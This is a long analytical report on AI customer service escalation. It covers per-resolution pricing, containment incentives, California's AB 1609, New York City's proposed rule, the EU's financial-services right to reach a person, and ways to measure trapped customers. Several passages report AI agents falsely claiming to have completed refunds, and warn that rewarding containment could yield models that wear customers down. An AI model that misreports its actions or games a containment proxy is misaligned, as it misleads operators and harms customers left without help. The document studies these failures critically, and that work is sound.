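Many companies buy their AI assistant from a vendor that charges for each resolution, so the contract has to define what counts as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Intercom's rules for Fin, which costs $0.99 per resolution. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* give those vendors' definitions. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, also gives its own.

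| Vendor | Does silence after an answer count? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Yes | Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. |
| HubSpot | Yes | The customer must not trigger a handoff within 72 hours. |
| SparrowDesk | Yes | The customer must not write again within 24 hours. |
| Zendesk | Not by itself, for billing | Further signals must confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. |
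| Atlassian | Not by itself | The AI must give a complete answer, and a language model must judge the issue resolved. |

Intercom openly says that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer over. Sher also writes that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but then describes an exception. An operator can have Fin collect more information before the transfer, and if the customer doesn't reply to that request, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Yet Fin's marketing page *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* states that Fin counts only cases where "the customer's issue was confirmed solved".

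HubSpot's rule has a different gap, because only a handoff that the customer sets off, by asking for a person or triggering a handoff rule, stops a conversation from counting as resolved. The conversation can still count as resolved if an employee notices that the AI is failing and takes over, or if the customer complains after the 72 hours are up.

Zendesk bills only for "verified" resolutions, which it checks with a language model (Zendesk, 2026). Since May 2026, the main automation rate on its dashboard has also included "contained" resolutions, where the AI handled a request without a person or follow-up. If 50 of an operator's 100 conversations ended in verified resolutions and 20 in contained ones, the reported rate would have risen from 50% to 70% without any change in the service. Zendesk told operators to expect an increase, but a manager with a target for this rate could now meet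 it with fewer verified resolutions.

One operator complained on a Zendesk page that an out-of-hours message had counted as an automated resolution under the company's older rules. The message only linked to a contact form, and nobody was available to take the chat.

### What a fee per resolution rewards

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that charging for results aligns the vendor's interests with the operator's, because the vendor usually earns nothing from an unresolved or escalated conversation. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, makes the opposing case for Decagon, a vendor that offers both outcome-based and per-conversation pricing. Jiang warns that a contract can count an upset user who leaves as a resolution, and reports that most of Decagon's customers choose a fixed price per conversation.

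A fee per resolution would reward the vendor for keeping customers with the AI too long, even if the contract counted only real solutions. Suppose the bank pays $0.99 for each problem the AI solves and nothing for failures or handoffs. When the AI has a 90% chance of failing a customer, the vendor still expects to earn about 10 cents if the AI keeps the case, and nothing if it hands the case over. But the bank wants a handoff whenever the chance of failure is above 35%.

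The bank could correct this by charging the vendor p for each failure. Ignoring the vendor's computing costs, keeping a case then pays when

0.99 × (1 − f) > p × f,

where f is the AI's chance of failure. For the vendor to break even at the bank's 35% threshold, p has to be $1.84. Alternatively, the bank could pay the vendor about $0.64 for each handoff.

Intercom has moved partly in this direction. It charges the full $0.99 when Fin completes a task that the operator has set up to end in a handoff, so it loses no revenue by handing over in those cases. Intercom explains that passing on a complex case with context can be the right outcome. It still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person, although operators can limit the effect by writing their own escalation rules.

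A fixed price per conversation removes the vendor's reason to avoid transfers, but also its direct reward for solving problems. CallMiner's article favours paying for usage, arguing that an operator that pays for wasted minutes will want the AI to transfer hopeless cases quickly. That is true only if the customer would eventually reach a person anyway. If the customer is likely to give up, the operator pays for a few more minutes of AI and saves the cost of staff. The bank saves $6 each time it avoids a handoff, about six times Intercom's fee, so its own incentive may matter more than the vendor's.

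### Training a model to avoid transfers

A developer could also train a model by rewarding it for every conversation that ends without a transfer. The model would then get the same reward for wearing customers down as for helping them. There seems to be no published example of a company doing exactly this, and two companies that have described their training used other rewards.

In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) trained Microsoft's support assistant to decide when to ask a clarifying question. They recorded each request for a human agent as a negative signal, because it cost the call centre money, but didn't train the system on that signal. The main reward was the customer's answer when the assistant asked whether it had solved the problem. The assistant also had to respect any request for a person, and the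 developers didn't let it experiment with breaking that rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of restriction when performance is hard to measure.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model at the technology company T-Tech to answer questions about a referral programme (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026). They rewarded it mainly for making claims that its evidence supported and for covering the relevant points in past staff replies. They used containment later, when they compared finished models on real customers and chose the in-house model with the highest containment rate.

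Choosing a model this way puts some of the same pressure on the system as training does. One choice between a few models probably does little harm, but a company that repeated it every month could gradually end up with models that are good at making people give up. T-Tech also checked for this kind of failure by tracking repeat contacts and requiring that fewer than 5% of the conversation segments experts reviewed contain critical errors.

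The software around a model can also block transfers. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), the system detects when a customer may need a person, but separate fixed rules decide whether to escalate. The software tracks earlier clarifications and requests for a person, so a single request may not be enough. This can prevent a transfer when a customer only mentions an "agent", but an operator with a containment target can easily tighten the rules to reduce transfers.

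### When a high containment rate is good

Human time is scarce, and many customers only want to know their balance. A live test at T-Tech shows that containment can rise because the service has improved. The company randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations each to a new model and its existing bot. Containment was 80.8% with the new model and 63.3% with the old bot, and staff spent 30.4% less time per customer with the new model.

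Customers also seem to have got better answers. With the new model, 28.9% made contact again within 48 hours, compared with 34.1% with the old bot. That drop alone would not be convincing, because customers who give up don't make contact again either. But experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new model's conversations they reviewed, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's.

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from ByteDance in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. In live tests, their system increased issue resolution by 23.67% and reduced transfers to staff by 6.6%.

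A better AI would also change the right containment rate for the invented bank. If it could resolve 60% of hard contacts instead of 30%, it would fail on exactly 35% of the contacts that the detector flags, and the bank would pay $36,000 a day in total whether it handed over all of them or none. With the weaker AI, handing over none cost $54,000 a day. Full containment can therefore be the worst policy for one system and as good as the baseline policy for another, although customers who ask for a person should still get one.

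A very low containment rate is also a warning sign. The bank's current AI can resolve 7,550 contacts a day. If containment fell to 50%, staff would take 5,000 cases a day, including at least 2,550 that the AI could have resolved. Those needless handoffs would waste $17,850 a day and make customers with real problems wait longer. The managers would be right to investigate, as long as they looked for the cause before setting a target.

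### How trapping and faking feed each other

After halving its handoffs, the bank leaves about 1,706 customers a day with an AI that can't solve their problem. A customer with a hard problem gains $13 by reaching a person, which is well worth the wait and the effort of faking a trigger. If a third of these 1,706 customers mumble until the system transfers them, handoffs rise by about 569 a day and containment falls from 87.75% to about 82%.

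The managers now see that they have missed their target and that unrecognised speech causes almost a third of handoffs. They might respond by requiring four failed attempts before a transfer instead of two. If each garbled attempt costs the caller $1 in effort, a customer with a hard problem still gains $5 by mumbling, even after subtracting the cost of the wait. An honest caller on a bad line also has to fail four times, and may hang up before then, which the bank would count as a contained call.

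The bank's records also become less useful. The bank logged the people who mumbled as speech recognition failures, so it may buy better speech recognition when it should be fixing how the AI handles missing payments. If it labels garbled speech as abuse instead, its detector will learn to flag people with speech impairments. The bank also counts customers who gave up as successes, and if developers use those conversations as examples of good service, they will train the next model on the answers that drove people away.

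Transferring customers when they sound angry can set off the same cycle. As more customers act furious to reach staff, the company has to raise the level of anger that triggers a transfer to keep its transfer rate down, and polite customers with serious problems become even less likely to get through.

Some evidence supports the separate steps, such as Komando's advice to feign confusion when a direct request fails and McDougall's trouble with the airline's phone system. Gartner also suggests that people who have struggled to get past a chatbot are more likely to choose another channel next time. But no one seems to have followed the whole cycle inside one company. An operator could test for it by restoring a plain route to a person for a random half of its callers. If garbled speech became less common in that half, some had probably been mumbling because asking didn't work.

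## Legal rights to reach a person

If the invented bank counts only its own losses, trapping a customer costs it $1.25 less than handing them to a person. A law can change that by requiring a route to a person and penalising companies that don't provide one. Efforts in the US Congress have failed so far, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). But in 2026 California passed such a law, New York City proposed a rule, and people buying financial services in the European Union gained a right to human help.

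### What California requires

California's governor signed AB 1609, a bill by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, on 28 September 2026. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that the right the bill creates starts on 1 January 2027.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally that serve customers with a California account address. It covers these businesses even if they don't use AI, because the duties also apply to ordinary phone lines. Banks are not exempt, but the law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for employees or other businesses, and telecoms and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. It also exempts services that people can use free with the option to pay later.

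During its regular business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. It meets this duty if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests".

Once a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to a person within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour, including time in queues for more senior staff. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

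The "good faith" standard makes these limits less strict than they look. A company meets it by using commercially reasonable and practicable measures designed to comply, even if some customers wait longer. The average wait at the bank's specialist desk is 14 minutes, and the simple queueing model implies that about a third of customers there would wait more than 15.

The law also excuses companies that can't comply because of events beyond their control, including IT outages. If the bank's payment system broke down, thousands of customers would need to reach a person, but the bank would also have its strongest legal grounds for not providing one.

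### How five minutes became fifteen

The January version of the bill was much stricter. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, it required human help within five minutes of a call and made large businesses offer phone service. The main changes came in April, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) described a version with longer time limits and a good-faith standard.

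| | March 2026 | April 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to reach a person** | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| **Total time on hold** | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Standard** | Strict limit | Good-faith effort | Good-faith effort |
| **Phone service** | Required | Customer chooses text, email or phone | Not required if the company has no phone service on 1 January 2027 |

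The April version also required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between connecting as soon as possible and making an appointment. The final text drops both requirements, so it seems to let a company give everyone a next-day appointment and never answer a request immediately. A customer who can't take the call at that time would have to ask again, and missed interviews in the SNAP food assistance programme show how many people a fixed appointment can shut out.

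### What the bank would have to change

Under AB 1609, a request triggers a handoff without the customer having to give a reason or show that the AI has failed. The bank therefore couldn't make a requested transfer depend on its 35% threshold.

The AI can still answer first, because the duty to connect a customer begins when they ask. It could probably keep trying after that, as long as the customer is already in the queue. The bank could therefore use the arrangement Oshrat and colleagues tested, where a chatbot works on the problem while the customer waits for a person. Refusing a request until the AI has made two attempts would be much riskier, since a customer would have good grounds to say that the route wasn't simple.

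Users have no reason to fake a trigger if asking for a person works equally well. At the $12 an hour used for the bank's customers, the $1 effort of faking is worth five minutes of waiting, so a customer who can simply ask has a reason to fake only if faking gets them to a person more than five minutes sooner. That could easily happen if the bank gave appointments to people who asked and put anyone who mumbled straight through. Customers would also still have a reason to invent fraud reports if the bank moved such reports up the queue without checking them.

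How much the penalties deter the bank depends on how courts count violations. A company faces up to $5,000 for its first violation and $10,000 for each one after that. The statute doesn't specify whether each ignored request counts separately. If each one does, ignoring a request to save $1.25 makes financial sense only when the chance of a $10,000 penalty is below one in 8,000. If a policy of ignoring requests counts as one violation, the bank would recover the first penalty in less than two days, since it gains roughly $3,900 a day by halving its handoffs.

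Only public prosecutors can bring a case under this law, so a customer who can't reach a person can't sue. One person's complaint about a lost afternoon may not interest a prosecutor, but a record of thousands of ignored requests might.

### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against what it calls "doom loops". As far as the published accounts show, the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, regardless of size. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that it covers any customer service system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, which includes old phone menus.

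*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a rule that would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. A business that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers.

The city would also presume that a business is acting deceptively and unconscionably if its automated system offers no way to reach a person. It would be up to the business to rebut this. The system is expected to let customers join the line for a person in a single step, such as pressing zero or saying "agent", and to tell them roughly how long they will wait.

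When no staff are available or the queue is unreasonably long, a business may choose from seven alternatives. Some are useful, such as a callback with a stated time for the reply. But the business may also choose just to tell customers when staff are on duty, which hardly helps someone reach a person while a thief is emptying their account.

Under this rule, a single request would put the customer in line for a person. The AI could answer first, provided the customer could still join the line in one step. When the line is short, customers would have little reason to mumble on purpose. When it is long, they would have a reason again if the bank gave an email address to those who asked for a person but still transferred those it couldn't understand. The bank should offer both groups the same alternatives, with exceptions for emergencies it can verify.

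### Counting the customers who come back

The New York proposal also deals with containment targets. At least once a year, businesses would have to count how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The first count depends on what "resolved" means. Under its baseline policy, the invented bank's AI keeps 7,550 contacts a day and solves about 6,590 of them. If the bank counted silence as a resolution, as some vendors do, it could report all 7,550 as resolved.

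The second count would make that harder to hide, because some of the other 960 customers would return within three days. As Brinsa points out, it would miss those who gave up. It would also include people who came back about something else. According to Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or got an alternative. The logs wouldn't show whether that person solved the problem.

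The fines are small, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Restitution could matter more. If the bank had to repay trapped customers their $15 share of each $20 loss, it would bear the whole loss and have the same 35% threshold as a bank that cares about its customers' losses. In practice, few trapped customers would get their money back, so the effect would be weaker.

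The proposal would also stop businesses from using their reliance on technology as a defence under any law the department enforces. A company couldn't excuse hiding the route to a person by blaming its AI vendor.

The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to comment before the city finalized the text. The city had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, who heads the department, told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

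According to the law firm WilmerHale, the department is writing a rule instead of immediately suing companies over trapped customers because it can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it completes a lengthy rulemaking process. A bill introduced in the city on 12 November would let it act faster.

### The European right that covers only financial services

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to talk to a person instead of a chatbot when they buy financial services online or by phone, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains. The right doesn't extend to other retailers, such as clothes shops, although Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (July 2026) reported that "shoppers" in Ireland would soon be able to speak to someone over the phone.

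The directive added a chapter on financial services to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. France's rules under it took effect on 19 June 2026, according to Entreprendre Service Public (2026), a French government site. Malta's consumer authority, the MCCAA, gives the same date in *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*. Ireland signed its version into law on 3 July.

When a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers must be able to "request and obtain human intervention" before they sign a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Mason Hayes & Curran says the right also applies in certain cases after they sign.

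A bank that sells loans through an AI assistant must therefore transfer customers to a person when they ask for one. The AI can explain the loan until they ask, since the right depends on a request. But most of the contacts in which people get stuck with the AI at the invented bank, such as those about missing payments and disputed fees, come from existing customers, whose rights are less clear.

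This gives some customers a new reason to lie about what they need. If the bank let people who wanted to buy something speak to a person but left existing customers with the AI, a customer with a missing payment could pretend to want a loan. The bank can avoid this by accepting requests for a person from both groups.

Existing customers have some other protections. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives people a right to human intervention, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives them a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. The GDPR right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, so it could cover a refused loan but probably not a chatbot's failure to find a payment.

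### Can a chatbot be the only way to contact a company?

Outside financial services, European consumers have to rely on a more general duty in the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires online sellers to give contact details that let consumers reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. A German consumer association argued that Amazon breached this duty by not displaying a phone number.

In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-649/17 that sellers don't always have to provide a phone number. Online chat or a callback can be enough if customers can easily find it, reach the company quickly and communicate efficiently (Unless, *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*).

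Unless, which sells AI customer service software, concludes that a good chatbot can pass this test and that the danger is a chatbot customers can't get past. But the "online chat" mentioned in the ruling can mean typing to a person, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an AI system can be the only contact. Lexis+, a legal research service, takes the stricter view that chatbots can't be the only channel. That seems the safer advice for a company like the invented bank. Its AI fails 70% of hard contacts, and the bank would struggle to show that those customers could communicate efficiently with it.

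The ruling creates no right to be transferred to a person on request. The operator may still let the AI try first, so users still have a reason to fake a trigger wherever a plain request doesn't work. The European Commission has found that consumers have no general right to insist on a person when dealing with a chatbot. The Commission may address this in its planned Digital Fairness Act, but it had not published a proposal by mid-October 2026.

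### Are the time limits too rigid?

California's bill drew most of the published objections. The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, responded to the five-minute limit in March with *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It acknowledged that reaching a person can be hard, but called the response times too rigid and criticised gaps in enforcement. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "vastly infeasible".

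Opponents of the five-minute limit had a strong case, because a company would have needed many idle staff to meet it during sudden rushes. The Assembly committee replied that the good-faith standard had greatly reduced the burden, and the later appointment option reduced it further.

The final limit may be too loose for customers. The Senate committee cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. But only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more. If people behave as they say, a company could answer every request within the legal limit and still lose most of the customers who asked for a person.

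InternetWorks, an industry group that opposed the deadlines, also told the Senate committee that they would push agents to put speed ahead of solving the problem. The law doesn't limit how long a conversation can last, but managers might still cut calls short to reach the next customer in time, as some did when they had bonuses for short calls. Booking appointments when the queue is long would be better than rushing callers.

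CalChamber also pointed out that checking a caller's identity can require documents that are easier to send online, and that recorded calls can contain sensitive information. These security concerns justify letting staff finish an identity check through a secure website, but they don't justify denying the customer a person, who can explain what to upload and what to do if the check fails.

### Who pays for the extra staff

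CalChamber predicted "massive costs" that would affect prices and the quality of service. The bank's illustrative figures support part of this. Honouring every request raises staff costs by $7,770 a day. Having fewer unresolved problems saves the bank about $4,490, counting only its $5 share of the cost of each, so it is about $3,280 a day worse off.

The bank's customers gain about $13,470 a day. If the bank passed its whole loss on to them, it would charge about 33 cents per contact, and they would still be much better off on average. These figures leave out waiting time and assume that everyone the AI fails asks for a person. They are also based on the bank's current AI. A company whose AI already solved nearly everything would pay for needless handoffs and have few trapped customers to help.

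Because of the costs, a company might oppose a rule that does more good than harm, and might not voluntarily offer an open route to a person.

Some supporters have a financial interest too. The bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, which told the Assembly committee that AI tools risk displacing customer service workers. Its members benefit if companies must keep more people on the phones, even for calls that don't need a person. The union also argued that people who get stuck in loops can lose access to services they depend on, which holds regardless of what happens to those jobs.

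### Which businesses the law should cover

CalChamber objected that the March bill would force online platforms to offer phone service even for free products. It also complained that the bill might cover a Californian studying in New York and didn't make clear which time zone set the hours. The final law largely resolves the first complaint by excluding free options and letting companies without phone lines use other channels. It addresses the second by basing coverage on the customer's account address and the hours on the business's own customer service schedule.

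In August, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, still opposed the bill covering services that businesses sell to each other (*AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots*, 2026). The final version widened the exemption for business lines to include channels reserved for communication between businesses.

InternetWorks argued that the bill would discourage useful AI, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties to everyone. That was a reasonable worry about the April version, which covered only large businesses that offered a chatbot, so a company could have escaped the law by switching its chatbot off. The final law covers large businesses whether or not they offer a chatbot, so removing it would not exempt them.

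However, it treats every request alike. Someone who wants to hear their balance has the same right to a person within 15 minutes or an appointment as someone whose rent payment has vanished. The bank can still connect people with urgent problems straight away and offer appointments to those who can wait.

The Senate committee quotes Zbur as arguing for the bill on the grounds that customers deserve a person who can understand their situation and help solve the problem. But the law defines a customer service agent by the kind of service they provide, and doesn't require that they be able to refund a charge or release a payment. So the Indian call centre whose first-level agents couldn't give refunds could have met the 15-minute limit on every call.

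## Checking whether the policy works

To check its escalation policy, the invented bank needs to know how each contact ended, how many handoffs were needless, and how many customers got stuck with the AI. All the bank's figures below are illustrative.

### Sorting contacts by how they ended

The bank should start by putting every ended contact into one of four groups.

| Group | What it covers | How the bank verifies it |
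|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The AI solved the problem. | The customer confirms it or the account records show it, and the customer doesn't come back about the same problem. |
| Transferred | A person took over. | The staff log shows a reply from a person. Joining a queue doesn't count. The bank checks separately whether the person solved the problem. |
| Abandoned | The customer left before getting an answer, or while waiting for a person. | The transcript and queue log show when they left. Staff ask a sample of them why. |
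| Unknown | The customer got an answer and went silent. | Staff follow up a random sample. |

Some vendors count silence as a resolution, so the "unknown" group is the one most likely to be missing from a dashboard.

A customer's confirmation is useful, but the customer may only be repeating what the AI told them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed conversations from a simulated customer service test. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the AI falsely claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

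Having another language model read the transcript doesn't reliably catch these cases. Advani tried five models as judges, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task description. They tended to take a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, so it is useful for choosing which conversations to check. But the bank can often look up whether the refund exists.

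To count repeat contacts, the bank should link phone calls, chats, emails, branch visits and complaints to the same account. Otherwise it will count a customer who gives up on the chatbot and visits a branch as a success. The time limit also affects the count. T-Tech counts returns within 48 hours, New York's proposed rule would use 72 hours, and Alibaba uses seven days. A 48-hour limit would miss someone who waits five days for a promised refund before contacting the bank again, while a longer limit would include more contacts about unrelated issues.

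Customers who give up don't come back, so the bank also needs the follow-up sample. Suppose its AI keeps 7,550 contacts each day, and in 4,000 of them the customer stops replying. Staff follow up on 400 of those 4,000 and find that 60 customers, or 15%, still have the problem. The 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 460 to 740 unsolved problems a day.

That range is right only if everyone replies. If 200 reply and 30 still have the problem, the rate among the 400 could be from 7.5% to 57.5%, depending on the 200 who didn't reply. Trying harder to reach a small sample is therefore better than surveying everyone. Ratings are worth collecting too, but they can fall without any clear rise in repeat contacts, as Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) considers the share of cases handled without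 staff together with satisfaction and task success.

### Estimating needless handoffs

Staff notes on whether the AI could have solved each case give a first estimate of needless handoffs. Staff know the details, but a case may look easier than it was once they have found the answer. They may also not know which records the AI can see. Someone worried about their job has a reason to say the AI would have failed, while someone tired of balance enquiries may say it would have succeeded. The bank can reduce these biases by having a second person judge cases using only the conversation before the transfer and a list of what the AI can do.

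The bank can also replay a sample of transferred cases through the AI. Stoianov and colleagues did this at T-Tech with 500 random conversations that staff had handled. They cut each one off at the customer's last message, gave the model the customer's records from that time, and had it produce the next step.

The final model gave a written answer in 88.9% of the cases, but it wouldn't necessarily have resolved that many. An AI judge found an unsupported claim or a broken rule in 8.6% of the answers, and only 71.5% of all the model's responses addressed what the customer needed. The replay also stopped after one step, so the customer had no chance to object or ask a second question. Replays like this can easily make handoffs look more needless than they were. They can also make handoffs look more necessary than they were if the records are incomplete, since the AI might have found the missing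 information by asking.

The measured problem rate also depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged problems in 8.6% of the final model's answers, but Kimi K3, another language model, flagged them in only 1.5%. All four judges the team tried still ranked the final model above an earlier version, so replays seem better for comparing versions than for estimating the number of needless handoffs.

Offline comparisons can mislead. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their model to follow the staff's usual answer templates. In head-to-head offline comparisons based on those templates, it beat the final model 74.2% of the time, excluding ties. With real customers, it finished fewer conversations without staff (78.6% compared with 84.4% for the final model), and experts found critical errors in more of its conversations (2.8% compared with 0.9%).

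A small live test avoids most of these problems. The AI could make one more attempt on a random 1% of the non-urgent contacts that the bank's detector flags, while the customer keeps their place in the queue. With about 25 test contacts a day, a month would be enough to estimate the share of handoffs that are needless, which is 39% at the bank, to within about 3.5 percentage points.

### Offering a random 1% of customers a person at once

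To estimate how many customers the AI traps, the bank can offer a person to a random 1% of all customers as soon as they make contact, and apply the usual policy to everyone else. The bank then compares the two groups' resolution rates, keeping customers who decline the offer in the first group. Comparing only those who accept with everyone else would be misleading, because people with hard problems are probably more likely to accept.

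The bank gets 10,000 contacts a day, so the test covers 100 a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. If the resolution rate is about 89%, as under the baseline policy, its standard error is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 3,000) = 0.0057,

or about 0.6 percentage points. The comparison group is so large that it would add almost nothing to this error if the bank could verify every outcome. More realistically, staff would follow up 3,000 customers in each group. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.8 points, and a gap of more than 1.6 points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

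If everyone accepted the offer, the resolution rate would rise 5.8 points, from 89.2% to 95%. If a random half accepted, it would rise 2.9 points, and the test could detect either increase.

The gain understates how many people are stuck, though. A 5.8-point gain is about 585 customers a day, but the AI keeps about 960 whose problems it can't solve. The gain is smaller because staff would fail about 50 of those 960, plus about 330 customers whom the AI would have helped. Comparing results by subject helps to separate these effects. At the bank, immediate access to a person would raise resolution from 75.5% to 95% for hard contacts and make no difference for routine ones. A large gain for missing payments and none for balance enquiries would show the bank where customers are getting stuck with the AI.

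The bank should randomly assign each customer, rather than each contact, to a policy and keep the customer in that group. If it reassigned customers at every contact, someone the AI failed on Monday could reach a person on Tuesday and count as a success for the wrong policy. Stoianov and colleagues assigned 19,118 customers this way when choosing between models.

This test can't show what would happen if everyone knew they could reach a person. Some customers who now mumble would ask instead, and others who are happy with the AI might stop using it. The test also adds only about 76 handoffs a day, which hardly affects the queue, while making the same offer to everyone could add as many as 7,550. It also leaves out customers who have already stopped contacting the bank.

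To learn about those effects, the bank could introduce and advertise an open route in randomly chosen regions for several months. The results would be less precise, because there would be only a few regions and they differ in many ways, but customers would have time to learn the rule and change their behavior.

### Testing with simulated customers

Before launch, the bank can have a language model play the customers. Each type of customer should bring some problems that the AI can solve and some that it can't, because a test with only hard problems would reward an AI that transfers everyone.

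| Simulated customer | If the AI can solve the problem | If the AI can't solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | It solves the problem, and transfers the customer if they ask. | It transfers the customer without repeating itself. |
| Confused | It asks a clarifying question, then solves the problem. | It transfers the customer if the reply is just as unclear. |
| Impatient | It solves the problem quickly. | It mentions the transfer or callback before the customer leaves. |
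| Faking | It offers the same route as a plain request, with no faster service. | It does the same. |

Some of the confused and faking customers should send exactly the same garbled messages, and the AI shouldn't lose points for treating them alike.

Many published tests are not designed to measure handoffs. τ-bench, a widely used one, checks whether an AI agent leaves a company's database in the right state and gives the customer the necessary information. An agent could therefore make all the right changes, needlessly transfer the customer and still pass. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) looked at 11 failures by GPT-5-mini on the test's successor, τ²-bench, and found one premature transfer, too few to estimate a rate.

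Deng and colleagues measured both unnecessary and missed handoffs. On 41 tasks where the agent should have approved the request and closed the case, 14 models handed 3.8% of neutral customers to a manager, compared with 31.2% of those who asked for reasons. On 34 tasks that required a handoff after a refusal, the models completed 71.6% of the handoffs with neutral customers, but only 47.7% when customers said "never mind" after the refusal, before the agent had taken a callback number and notified the manager. Agents could probably avoid many of these failures by offering the callback in the same message as the refusal.

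Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96.3% of the tasks that required a handoff, while MiniMax M3, with its reasoning switched off, completed 17.1%. This gap, like the differences that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found, is a reason for the bank to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, built 500 scenarios from real support calls and counted an appropriate transfer as a pass. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, passed 90.6% of the automatic checks, such as whether it used the right software tools. But those checks can't show whether a transfer was appropriate. Five AI judges, which could assess this, passed between 33.8% and 58.6% of GPT-5.4's conversations. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall pass rate also doesn't separate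 needless and missed transfers from other failures.

*SCOPE* (2026) uses a clearer rule, marking an agent wrong if it escalates without good reason or fails to escalate when it should. Giving out a general support number doesn't count as escalating. The bank should report the two errors separately and have people check a sample of the judges' decisions. In Atreya and colleagues' tests at NatWest, AI and human raters agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

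Deng and colleagues paired eight customer types with a persona, but none of them fakes a trigger. The closest example is in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), where a customer of a simulated bank falsely claims that the bank has approved all their disputed payments and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Errors of this kind made up about 4% of the failures. The best agent completed 25.5% of all tasks on a single try, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of them on all four tries. Newer models should do better, but the bank should still run each test several times, because an agent that transfers a customer correctly once may not do so again.

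### How far to trust simulated customers

Simulated customers can behave quite differently from real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed.

Real people then tried 18 of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with American participants was only 39.0%. Simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than real people, which is a problem when testing how an AI handles impatience.

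Simulated customers may also be too easily satisfied. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated customer who had asked for a logo and banner gave similar approval to an agent that delivered the files and one that supplied only the prompts for making them. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) recommends simulated shoppers for early tests but finds them poor at capturing satisfaction. The bank can use simulated customers to find faults cheaply, but it shouldn't use their success rate to predict how many real customers will be unable to reach a human.

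### Comparing groups of customers

An average success rate can hide a group that the AI serves badly. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Everyone typed, so speech recognition can't explain the difference. Differences between participants from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

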